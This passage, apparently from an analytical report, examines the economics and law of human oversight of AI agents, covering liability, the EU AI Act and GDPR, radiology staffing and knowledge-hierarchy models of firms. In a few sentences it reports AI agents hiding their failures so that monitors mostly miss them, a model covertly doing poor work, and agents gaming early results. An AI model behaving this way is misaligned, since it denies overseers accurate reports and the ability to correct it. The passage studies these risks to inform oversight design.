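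A firm can also check outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers or a battery lasts ten hours. Catalini and colleagues stress that the firm needs to verify only what an agent produced, even if it can't explain how the agent works. But a bad outcome may become apparent only after the harm is done. They cite the drug thalidomide, which reached patients before anyone had established its long-term effects.

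Small trials reduce that danger for decisions that a firm repeats often. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a firm needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. A firm can do this for parcel sorting, but not for advice on its only merger. The merger's results would also take years to appear and would be hard to separate from everything else that had happened to the business. The system could also learn to produce good early results, as in Catalini and colleagues' example of agents that improve quarterly figures while the real failure stays hidden for years.

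A firm can put the same problem to two independently developed systems that can't communicate. If they give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, and a person can see that without understanding either. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because both systems may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. Agreement among many proof checkers is more convincing because each follows known rules that people can inspect.

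People can no longer check work by reading it once they can't follow it. An explanation from the system helps only if somebody can test it, since a system that is wrong or hiding something can still write a persuasive one. Similarly, an AI reviewer's approval is useful only if somebody knows how often the reviewer catches real errors. With today's work, a firm can measure this by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer reports. With work beyond human understanding, nobody would know whether the planted errors resembled the real ones.

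## Why law and liability keep people in charge

A firm may have to keep a person in charge of its agents even if that person can't improve the work. When an agent causes harm, the victim needs somebody to hold responsible, and the law requires a person to take part in some decisions. The number of jobs this creates depends mostly on what each rule requires a person for. If every decision needs a person, there is more work for people as agents make more decisions, but a rule that requires one person per company creates only one job at each company, however many copies it runs.

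### Who answers for an agent's mistakes

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that customers could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. When Moffatt complained to a Canadian tribunal, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for what it had said. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

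*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and an American one, *Mobley v. Workday*. In the American case, a judge let a claim go ahead on the basis that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent, so the supplier may share the employer's liability. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and accused it of testing very capable models without adequate safeguards. All three cases are against companies, because an AI system owns nothing, holds no licence and can't go to prison.

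Whether liability leads a company to hire overseers depends on the kind of liability. Under *strict liability*, the company pays for harm it causes however careful it was, while under *negligence* it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a company's AI agents make 100,000 decisions a year, and one in 1,000 causes $20,000 of harm. Human review costs $10 per decision and catches only 30 percent of the harmful ones.

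| | No human review | Human review of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | $0 | $1 million |
| Harm to customers | $2 million | $1.4 million |
| Firm's total cost under strict liability | $2 million | $2.4 million |
| Firm's total cost under negligence, if courts accept review as reasonable care | $2 million | $1 million |

The firm pays for the review under negligence but not under strict liability. If each decision takes six minutes to review, the firm employs about five full-time reviewers under negligence, and they prevent 60 cents of harm for every dollar they cost. A court that weighed the cost of the review against the harm it prevents wouldn't require it. But courts have often judged doctors by what other doctors usually do, and a profession's habits can change slowly. So liability can keep reviewers employed long after they stop being worth their pay.

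A firm may also want someone who personally has something to lose. An engineer who signs off a dangerous bridge can lose the right to practise, which gives the customer some reason to trust the signature. The person's savings are a weaker guarantee, because someone with $500,000 can't compensate the victims of a $50 million accident. In practice, the employer and its insurer have to.

### What the rules require

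#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its main oversight duties to *high-risk* systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, border control and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that fixes bugs in a shop's website would not.

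Article 14 applies to the design of the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what the people overseeing it must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay alert to automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. The article sets no minimum number of overseers and no limit on how many systems each person may oversee, and it leaves employers free to organise the work. An employer could lawfully have one person oversee fifty hiring agents if that person could still do so effectively.

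For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the system's logs must also identify the people who did the checking. If a system produced 1,000 matches a day and each of the two people needed three minutes per match, the checks would take 100 hours of work a day, and the number of people needed would grow in proportion to the number of matches.

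As of December 2026, neither article applies. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The law firm Cooley dates the change to 27 July, six days before the deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which generally include medical devices.

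Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make such systems comply. A company could therefore install a hiring system in November 2027 and avoid the oversight duties for years, although suppliers update agents so often that few may stay exempt for long.

Article 14 also fits some agents badly. A person can reverse a recommendation to reject a job applicant, but an agent running a business may make hundreds of small choices that each look reasonable. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them, and the shop had lost money by the end of the month. A later version, with a second AI agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's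 offices but lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*. An overseer with a stop button would have needed to spot the pattern in these choices early enough to step in.

#### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision made *solely* by automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

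The article doesn't specify how many people must be involved or how long they must spend. European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture isn't enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts have enforced this. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

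In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a firm could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that this would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that member states' governments in the Council appeared to have dropped the change. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency Note* (2026), from June, lists more than a dozen ways to simplify the GDPR, none of which changes Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position in October, but Parliament had yet to agree its own. The 2018 text remains in force.

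#### Two American rules and company law

The United States has no general equivalent, but it has strict rules for particular jobs. A California law that took effect in January 2025 bars health insurers from using AI alone to refuse care as medically unnecessary. A licensed doctor or other health professional competent in the clinical question must make that decision. The law doesn't require a person to review approvals, so insurers need these professionals only for cases they want to refuse, delay or change.

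Federal law has long required a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram. To stay qualified, the doctor must read at least 960 mammograms every two years. These rules set a standard of competence and, in effect, require one person per examination.

Company law puts people at the top of the firm. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be a human being. Britain requires at least one human director. But Delaware doesn't extend its rule to limited liability companies, and the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law could let software control such a company in practice.

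| Rule | Number of people | Competence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most high-risk uses | None fixed | Competence, training and authority | Override or stop the system |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two per match, with exceptions | Competence, training and authority | Confirm the match before anyone acts |
| GDPR, Article 22 | None fixed, but someone must take part or be available on request | Enough to change the decision, under regulators' guidance | Change the decision |
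| California health insurance | In effect, one per refusal | Licence and relevant clinical knowledge | Make the decision |
| US mammography | In effect, one per examination | Medical training and regular practice | Interpret the image |
| Company law | At least one director per company | Very little | Direct the company |

A firm must add people in proportion to the work only where a rule requires human involvement in each match, refusal or examination. Under the other rules, it can assign more AI copies to each overseer for as long as the overseers can plausibly do what the law requires.

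### Radiology

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The next year the AI system CheXNet beat radiologists on some chest X-ray tests. Garicano (2025) reports in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* that both demand for radiologists and their pay had nevertheless reached record levels.

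Garicano draws on US figures from Deena Mousa's *The algorithm will see you now* (2025). Radiologists earned an average of $520,000 in 2025, 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly 36 percent over that decade, so radiologists' real pay rose by about 9 percent. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places, 4 percent more than the year before. By then the US regulator had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology.

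Some systems can work without a radiologist. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit won European approval for software that reports on chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal, and passes the rest to a doctor. Most products have a narrower role, such as flagging a possible stroke so that a doctor sees the scan sooner.

Garicano says a person is still needed partly because of liability and partly because real patients vary, so their scans may look unlike the ones a system learned from. Mousa found malpractice policies that cover a diagnosis only if a licensed doctor has reviewed it. Under such a policy, a hospital that let software diagnose alone could have to pay for any mistake itself, even if the software made fewer mistakes than its doctors.

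Juries may also make doctors more cautious about overruling AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave mock jurors an invented case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 56 percent sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 73 percent did when an AI system had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it. Radiologists who face this legal risk may start to follow AI against their own judgement.

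Mousa cites research in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They also talked to patients and other doctors, supervised scans and taught. If AI halved the time they spent on images, each radiologist could handle 22 percent more work. If it cut that time to zero, each could handle 56 percent more. A hospital would then need fewer radiologists only if its workload grew by less than 56 percent. Ageing populations and cheaper scans both increase the number of scans.

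We can't tell from the record pay how much of the demand comes from law. The United States limits the number of doctors it trains, which would keep pay high in any case, and early AI systems were often unreliable outside the hospitals that had supplied their training data. The figures are also from 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since.

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so they give clearer evidence of what a staffing rule does. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI sent higher-risk images to two readers and the rest to one. Radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do, and the screening found 29 percent more cancers. AI had taken over much of the second reader's job, which shows that it can remove almost half the human work on a task while a doctor still signs every result.

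### Overseers in name only

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 human oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that most people can't do what these policies expect of them. In experiments Green ran with Yiling Chen, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend or miss court, with an algorithm's prediction in front of them. Their predictions were worse than the algorithm's alone, and they couldn't judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's.

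Green's deeper objection is that the requirement can do harm. A government can defend a faulty algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, then blame the official when the decision is wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

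Nominal oversight also creates very little work, because the number of jobs depends far more on how long reviewers spend on each case than on whether the law requires a reviewer. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figures are right, the refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time, less than a third of one full-time job over the two months. At five minutes each, they would have taken about 25,000 hours, the work of about 70 full-time doctors over the same period.

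One answer to Green is to design the role better. An employer can set a minimum time for each case, hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has reached their own, plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and ensure that nobody is penalised for disagreeing with the system. Regulators can ask for the results, since a reviewer who has approved 10,000 decisions in a row, including the planted errors, isn't providing oversight. But these measures raise the cost of each decision, and they can't help if the reviewer lacks the knowledge to judge the case.

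Sampling and audit need far fewer people. If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, an auditor has to check about 300 random cases to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, whether the agents made 100,000 decisions or 10 million. At five minutes a case, that takes 25 hours. But an audit protects the public in general and does little for a person whose loan the system wrongly refused. That person needs a right to have somebody look at their case, which Article 22 provides. Green favours a different institutional check, in which an agency has to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and get public approval before it starts.

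Governments could also let firms use AI without an overseer but make them pay for all the harm it causes. A firm would then have reason to hire only those reviewers who prevent more harm than they cost, which in the earlier example means none. IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image, is a medical precedent. American regulators authorised it in 2018, and its maker accepted liability for the diagnoses and took out malpractice insurance.

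Liability works only if the company can pay. A start-up worth $1 million can lose only that much in a $100 million accident, so the law would have to require insurance. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage firms from using agents at all unless the firms have practical ways to manage and insure the risk. They propose registering every agent to an identified person or company, with legal limits that software checks before the agent acts. Someone would then be responsible for each agent without having to approve what it does. The proposal would help victims work out whom to sue, but Blycha and colleagues list testing it in practice among the open questions.

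### Rules under competition

A country that requires overseers could lose work to one that doesn't, since an agent-hour in the cost example at the start cost $25 with an overseer and $5 without one. Whether it does depends on where the rule applies. The AI Act covers suppliers anywhere in the world that sell in the EU, and systems whose output people use there. An American company that screens applicants for European jobs will have to design its system for human oversight, just as a German one will.

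Foreign rivals have an advantage when they sell outside the country that requires human oversight, or when the requirement applies to how a firm makes its exports. But the cost matters only if oversight is a large part of the price. A carmaker wouldn't move abroad to save on reviewing job applications, but a company whose whole business is processing insurance claims might.

Governments have already responded to this pressure. When negotiators agreed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules, the European Commission presented the change as part of a plan to boost Europe's competitiveness, and a Council statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* welcomed a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The reasons stated in the law are more practical, including unfinished technical standards and countries' delays in setting up national authorities. Lawmakers left the duties in Article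 14 unchanged, and the Council seems to have resisted changing Article 22. When China loosened its robotaxi rule, it still required remote operators but let each one oversee more vehicles.

That may be the more common outcome. A human director costs a company one salary, so companies would gain little from abolishing the requirement. A small country could still attract business by registering companies without one, much as some countries attract shipowners with looser rules. A rule that requires ten minutes of an expert's time for every decision costs much more, and firms will push to shorten the ten minutes before they try to remove the rule. Doctors and lawyers will defend the requirements that protect their work, and an accident can quickly make voters want stricter ones.

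Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require a competent overseer, and under Article 14 that person should be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output. If nobody could do this for a superintelligent AI, a strict reading would keep it out of every high-risk use in Europe, however well it performed elsewhere. A loose reading would let firms appoint overseers who did not understand what they were approving.

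## Economic models of who works and who supervises

Where no law requires an overseer, a firm will pay for one only if that person makes the work better or cheaper. Economists have a standard model of when this happens, which they built for human managers and recently extended to AI. In the model, managers are worth their wages because they solve problems that the workers below them can't.

### Passing hard problems up

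*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) showed that a hierarchy is a natural way to organise knowledge when it is hard to match each problem with somebody who can solve it. Workers learn to handle the common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialised *solvers*. In many call centres, for example, the person who answers the phone can reset a password but passes an unusual billing error to a specialist.

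Suppose each worker takes on one problem an hour. Let *z* be the share of problems a worker can solve alone, and *h* the share of an hour that a solver spends on each question. A worker asks 1 − z questions an hour on average, which take up h(1 − z) of the solver's time. One solver can therefore support

n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. If the workers are AI agents and the solver is a person, *n* is the span.

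If a question takes 12 minutes (h = 0.2) and the workers solve 80 percent of problems alone, one solver can support 25 of them. If the workers improve to 95 percent, one solver can support 100. The span grows much faster as workers improve than it does in the fan-out formula for robots, because the solver hears only about failures, while the robots' overseer had to attend to every agent in every round.

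A team solves more problems than its members would separately. Twenty-five workers who each solve 80 percent of their problems, and a solver who can solve 95 percent, would solve 20.95 problems an hour in total if they all worked alone. As a team they solve 23.75, even though the solver no longer takes on any problems of their own.

Competition between firms sorts people into the two roles. The most knowledgeable become solvers, because a solver can use the same knowledge on a whole team's problems. If knowledge is spread evenly across the population, from people who can solve no problems to people who can solve all of them, and h is still 0.2, about the top 10 percent become solvers. If each solved problem is worth $100, the most knowledgeable person earns $186 an hour, compared with $100 working alone.

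### AI as worker and as solver

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to this model. Firms use compute to run AI agents, which all have the same knowledge and can each do whatever a person with that knowledge could. A firm can let an agent work alone, put agents under a human solver, or have agents answer human workers' questions. It never puts an AI solver over AI workers, because the solver would know nothing that the workers didn't. Real firms do put lead agents over helper agents, but mostly to divide up the work, and the model leaves out that purpose.

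Suppose the AI solves 80 percent of problems. The equations in the paper then give these roles for the example population:

| Share of problems a person can solve alone | Role |
|---|---|
| Under 23% | Worker who takes questions to an AI agent |
| 23% to 80% | Worker who takes questions to a person |
| 80% to 85% | Solver for human workers |
| Over 85% | Solver for AI agents, 25 at a time |

AI supervises some people here, and other people supervise AI. In general, human workers know no more than the AI, and human solvers know at least as much as it does.

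This AI doubles the share of people who are solvers, from about 10 to 20 percent, because there are now many AI workers to support. With an AI that solves 95 percent of problems, only the top 5 percent of people remain solvers, and those who can solve 90 to 95 percent go back to being workers. Ide and Talamàs call the first AI "basic" and the second "advanced". The same system could be basic in a country with a highly educated workforce and advanced in a poorer one.

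People's pay depends on the rental price of compute. Ide and Talamàs assume there are more agents than people can work with, and even more tasks than agents, so some agents work alone. An agent that solves 80 percent of $100 problems earns $80 an hour. If compute cost less, any firm could profit by renting another agent, so competition drives the price up to $80.

A worker who takes questions to an AI agent earns the value of the compute they save. If *r* is the price of an agent-hour,

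worker's pay = r × (1 − h(1 − z))

A person who can solve 20 percent of problems asks an agent about the other 80 percent, which uses 0.16 agent-hours. An agent working alone would have needed a full hour, so the person saves 0.84 agent-hours and earns $67.

A human solver earns the value of the extra output their knowledge adds. A solver who can handle 95 percent of problems raises the output of 25 agents from $2,000 an hour to $2,375. The firm pays $2,000 an hour for compute, which leaves $375 an hour for the solver.

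### Scarce compute, scarce tasks or scarce people

Compute may eventually outgrow the supply of tasks. In 2025, Garicano returned to the model to ask who would then have work and who would get the income. The answer depends on whether compute is scarce and whether the AI is *autonomous*, meaning that it can complete a job without needing a human to do any part of it.

While compute is scarce, everyone works. Workers save compute, and solvers get more output from it. Both compute and labour earn income, but the right to work on a task is worth nothing because tasks are plentiful.

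If compute is abundant and the AI is autonomous, some agents are idle and the price of compute falls to zero. Tasks are now the scarce input, so whoever controls them, such as a company with loyal customers or a licence to operate, can charge for access. In the example, an agent can earn $80 on a task, so the right to do the task costs $80. A firm that paid this would have nothing left to pay a person who, even with the AI's help, produced no more than $80. Everyone who knows less than the AI, four people in five in the example, therefore loses their job. The others still have work handling the AI's failures.

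If compute is abundant but every task requires some human action, people are the scarce input. Compute and tasks are then both free, everyone has a job, and labour gets all the income. Pay also becomes much more equal, because free AI help is most valuable to the least knowledgeable people.

The table shows hourly income in the example for an AI that solves 80 percent of problems.

| | Before AI | Scarce compute, autonomous AI | Abundant compute, autonomous AI | Abundant compute, human act required |
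|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who solves 20% alone | $75 | $67 | $0 | $80 |
| Person who solves 95% alone | $125 | $375 | $375 | $101 |
| One agent-hour of compute | – | $80 | $0 | $0 |
| Right to one task | $0 | $0 | $80 | $0 |

Ide and Talamàs find that experts do better when AI is autonomous, while everyone else does better when a human must be involved. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, because requiring human involvement leaves some compute idle. A government that imposed this requirement to protect wages would therefore give up some output.

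Garicano considers radiology a current example of the last column. The model predicts that experts earn less when their AI help is free and each task still needs a person, but radiologists' pay has risen. The limited supply of doctors probably explains part of the difference.

### What it costs to create a task

Firms can also create new tasks. For example, a hospital might want to check on every patient daily after surgery. Before an agent can do that, somebody has to specify the job, provide the right data, arrange a way to verify the result and make it safe to pay for. Garicano calls the cost of this preparation the "packaging cost". As long as it is lower than what AI can earn on the task, firms keep creating tasks until they have used up the spare compute.

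With the same AI, a new task brings in $80 on average. If packaging costs $50, competition sets the price of a task at $50, which leaves $30 for compute. Compute has a positive price again, so people who save compute have work. If packaging costs $90, nobody creates new tasks, the price of compute stays at zero, and the owners of existing tasks keep the full $80.

Garicano concludes that mass displacement can happen only if AI is autonomous, there is more compute than tasks, and the packaging cost is too high for firms to create new tasks. Cheaper verification, clearer liability and better access to data would help prevent it.

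Wages would stay above zero under this argument, but they could still be very low. At a packaging cost of $50, the person who solves 20 percent of problems alone earns $25 an hour, down from $67 when tasks were free. At $79, that person earns 84 cents an hour. An economy could avoid collapse, as Garicano defines it, and still leave most people unable to live on their pay.

Garicano also assumes that packaging always costs the same and that a solved problem is always worth the same. Firms will probably meet the most valuable needs first, so later tasks will be worth less. If additional tasks lowered the value of a solved problem from $100 to $60, the AI would earn an average of $48 per task, and firms would stop creating tasks that cost $50 to package. But better AI would make more tasks worth packaging, because it solves more of each batch and may also do some of the packaging.

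### When AI knows more than everyone

The next table follows the example population as the AI improves, with compute scarce throughout.

| Hourly income | Before AI | AI solves 80% | AI solves 95% | AI solves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least knowledgeable person | $71 | $64 | $76 | $80 |
| Most knowledgeable person | $186 | $500 | $500 | $100 |
| One agent-hour of compute | – | $80 | $95 | $100 |

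The most knowledgeable person earns $500 an hour until the AI can solve every problem, and then their pay falls by four-fifths. At 12 minutes a question, this person answers five questions an hour and earns $100 for each. Better agents ask fewer questions, but the person can then support more of them. If the AI solved 99.9 percent of problems, one person could support 5,000 agents and would still answer five questions an hour. Once the AI never fails, the agents have no questions. In the December 2024 version of their paper, Ide and Talamàs (2024) explain that the top experts lose because they can no longer use AI to get more value from their own knowledge.

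Experts who can't solve every problem lose their advantage earlier. Somebody who can solve 95 percent of problems earns $375 when the AI solves 80 percent, $250 when it solves 90 percent and $95 when it also solves 95 percent. Nobody can solve everything, so AI would overtake people one field and one expert at a time, and the sudden fall in the table describes only the last person it overtakes.

A superintelligent AI knows more than any human, so consulting a person would add nothing. But people could still work below it while compute is scarce. A person who can't solve anything alone would ask the AI about every task, using 0.2 agent-hours each time. The AI would need a full agent-hour to do the task itself, so the person saves 0.8 agent-hours and earns $80.

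That result holds only if explaining a task takes much less compute than doing it. This is plausible for repairing a boiler, where the AI can tell somebody which valve to replace. It is much less plausible for writing a contract, because an AI that has worked out what the contract should say has already done most of the work. If helping a person uses as much compute as doing the job, employing that person saves no compute, and the firm has no reason to do it. Serôdio's argument that scarce chips would preserve human jobs has the same weakness.

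Pay would also fall with the price of compute. Ide and Talamàs assume a fixed amount of compute, but chipmakers can build more. If they could supply agent-hours at $5, competition would push the price towards $5, and the person who saves 0.8 agent-hours would earn $4. If an agent could do an hour of human work in six minutes, those earnings would fall to 40 cents.

Restrepo's chapter for the same conference volume as Garicano's 2025 paper goes further and studies an economy in which computers can do all relevant work without human input or guidance. The economic problem is then how to allocate a growing but finite stock of compute.

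In the model, people have no work left if superintelligent AI is autonomous and compute is abundant. Human oversight then survives only if something requires a human to act. Such a requirement would greatly benefit workers, because everyone would earn $100 an hour regardless of what they knew, with the AI supplying all the knowledge.

But the model assumes that the human act takes up as much of a person's time as the whole task. If the law required only a signature, and each one took a minute, one person could sign off 60 tasks an hour. People would be scarce only if there were more than 60 tasks an hour for each available person. With fewer tasks, signers would compete for work and their pay would fall towards zero.

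The model also assumes that everybody knows what counts as a solved problem, so it leaves out people who set goals. They may still have a role after AI knows more than they do.

### Agents that don't know they are wrong

The model puts all knowledge on a single scale, so whoever ranks higher can solve everything that those below them can. But real AI systems fail at some things that people find easy. Suppose an AI solves 95 percent of problems and a person solves only 60 percent, but the person can solve half of the problems that defeat the AI. Supervising 100 agents, the person would get five questions an hour and answer 2.5 of them correctly. That is worth $250 an hour, compared with $60 for working alone. People can therefore be useful supervisors of an AI that knows more than they do overall, as long as they can solve some of the problems it can't.

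The same reasoning applies to two different AI systems, and a second AI may be much cheaper than a person. Ide and Talamàs assume a single AI because firms would rent their compute to run the best one, but they note that weaker models can remain in use if they need far less compute. A firm could then have a small model do the routine work and pass the questions it can't answer to a large one, which would compete with human solvers for those questions.

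Workers in the model also always know when they have failed, and they honestly ask for help. Suppose instead that agents solve 95 percent of problems but notice only three-fifths of their failures. They ask 3 questions per 100 tasks instead of 5, so one person can support 167 agents instead of 100. Having more agents per person and fewer interruptions looks like a sign of better agents, but 2 in every 100 tasks are wrong without anyone knowing. Agents that hide their failures have the same effect, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it when one of its models did so.

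If agents can't be trusted to report their failures, the solver has to check their work. Let *v* be the share of an hour it takes to check one task. The span becomes

n = 1 / (v + h(1 − z))

If checking each task takes six minutes (v = 0.1), raising the agents' success rate from 80 to 95 percent increases the span from 7 to 9. These figures are much closer to what office overseers manage in practice than the 25 and 100 given by the original formula. Even perfect agents would increase the span only to 10, so a firm with reliable agents would gain far more from halving the checking time than from improving the agents further.

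Some newer models include checking. One, by Xu and colleagues, adds human validation to a knowledge hierarchy. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) report in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* that the model's results depend on whether AI automates work or assists people, and on whether a firm uses AI in place of workers or experts.

### Adding risk and layers of management

Banerjee and colleagues build a different kind of model themselves. They take a single task and ask whether a person or an AI agent can do it at the lowest cost, counting the cost of things going wrong. A firm should switch to AI if

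AI's cost + λ × AI's risk < person's cost + λ × person's risk

where λ converts risk into money, and is higher for more cautious firms. A person's risk includes mistakes, absence and leaving the job. For AI, the firm adds up reliability, legal compliance and reputation, giving each its own weight.

Suppose a person costs $50 to assess a loan application and their risk adds $5. An AI agent costs $5, and its risks add $15 for reliability, $20 for compliance and $10 for reputation. The AI is cheaper, at $50 in total against $55 for the person. If a new law raises the compliance risk to $30, the AI's total becomes $60 and the person keeps the job. Even if a superintelligent system had no reliability risk, a large enough legal penalty for using it alone would keep a person in the role.

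Under this rule, a firm gives the whole task to whichever option is cheaper. If the law requires people to assess at least 10 percent of applications and AI is cheaper, people will assess exactly 10 percent. Most firms would still use both people and AI, because which one is cheaper depends on the task.

Banerjee and colleagues also model firms with several layers of management. Pay rises at each step up the hierarchy, by a larger percentage in firms with more layers. For example, if each layer adds 10 percentage points to the rise, pay increases by 30 percent per step in a firm with three layers of managers and by 50 percent in a firm with five. If workers cost $50 an hour, the top manager costs $110 an hour in the first firm and $380 in the second. Firms therefore have a strong reason to remove layers if AI can do some of the managers' work.

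If a firm removes a layer, each remaining manager has to supervise more people or agents. In a firm with 1,000 workers, each manager supervises an average of 10 with three layers and 32 with two. Banerjee and colleagues prove that AI never makes the best hierarchy deeper, but their proof depends on assuming that a firm with AI can always remove a layer above the number that is best for an all-human firm without raising its costs, which is very close to assuming the conclusion.

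Banerjee and colleagues' argument about middle managers is more informative. Replacing a senior person saves more money, but accountability and legal risk make senior roles harder to hand over to AI. Suppose a firm has four levels, and replacing one person would save $100, $60, $40 or $20 an hour, from top to bottom. If the firm could hand over 10, 40, 50 and 60 percent of the roles at those levels, the average saving per role would be $10, $24, $20 and $12 an hour. The second level from the top would then be the most exposed. With different numbers, the top or bottom level could be the most exposed, and Banerjee and colleagues don't estimate the numbers for real firms.

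The two kinds of model differ on how AI affects skilled workers. In the knowledge hierarchy, the people who know most are the last to lose their advantage. In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, AI can profitably replace only workers above a certain skill level, because their pay rises with skill faster than the cost of AI rises with ability. The results differ because Banerjee and colleagues hold the task fixed, so extra skill raises a worker's pay but not their output. An experienced accountant doing routine bookkeeping is expensive for that job and easy to replace, but could be worth much more to the firm handling the cases that 25 agents couldn't resolve.

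## How the choice changes the size and structure of firms

If AI can take over supervision, firms may grow larger than human managers could handle. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, quote the economist Frank Knight, who observed in 1933 that the chance of monopoly profits gives a firm a powerful incentive to keep expanding. But human firms stop growing, largely because people are hard to manage in large numbers, and AI could ease or remove that limit.

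### Why firms stop growing

Ronald Coase gave the classic explanation of why firms exist and what limits their size in 1937. Buying something on the market costs more than its price, because the buyer has to find a supplier, agree on terms and make sure the supplier keeps to them. A firm avoids these *transaction costs* by employing people and telling them what to do. But managers have limited attention, so directing people gets more expensive as a firm grows. The firm stops expanding when doing one more job itself would cost more than paying another firm to do it.

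Oliver Williamson modelled the problem of control in 1967. As Klein and Wieczorek (2026) explain in *The Headless Firm*, information degrades as it passes through layers of managers, so each layer passes on only a fraction β of the control it receives, and the losses multiply. Suppose each manager directs ten people and β is 0.9. A firm with 1,000 workers has three steps from top to bottom and gets 73 percent of the work it would get under perfect control. A firm with a million workers has six steps and gets 53 percent. A thousand of the smaller firms would together produce 37 percent more than the larger one.

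AI could shrink this loss in two ways. If it passed on instructions and reports more accurately, so that β rose to 0.99, the firm with a million workers would get 94 percent. If it let each manager direct 100 people instead of ten, the same firm would need only three steps and would get 73 percent.

Hadfield and Koh argue that the usual obstacles come from human nature. People can pass on only part of what they know, and they do it slowly. Most would also rather not work, so firms pay to monitor them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and a developer can try to design them not to shirk. The advantage in shirking is less certain, since OpenAI found one of its models covertly doing poor work on some tasks.

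### A firm made entirely of copies

Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes what might happen if those obstacles disappeared, assuming AI can do practically anything a person can. A company with one AI engineer as good as Google's best could run a million copies of it. It could also copy a team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer, all following one plan.

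Patel calls the AI at the centre "mega-Sundar", after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A human chief executive relies on summaries and can't absorb what hundreds of teams are learning. Mega-Sundar would send out specialised copies and take back what each had learned. The copies would exchange the numbers inside the model without turning them into words, so almost nothing would get lost. Since one good decision at that level can be worth billions, Patel thinks Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on compute for this one role. At $17.40 per agent-hour, the middle estimate for Claude Fable 5 given earlier, that budget would pay for about 650,000 copies running all year.

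A successful AI firm could also copy everything that made it work to start a new firm in another industry. Human companies can't do this with their culture or know-how, because both depend on particular people.

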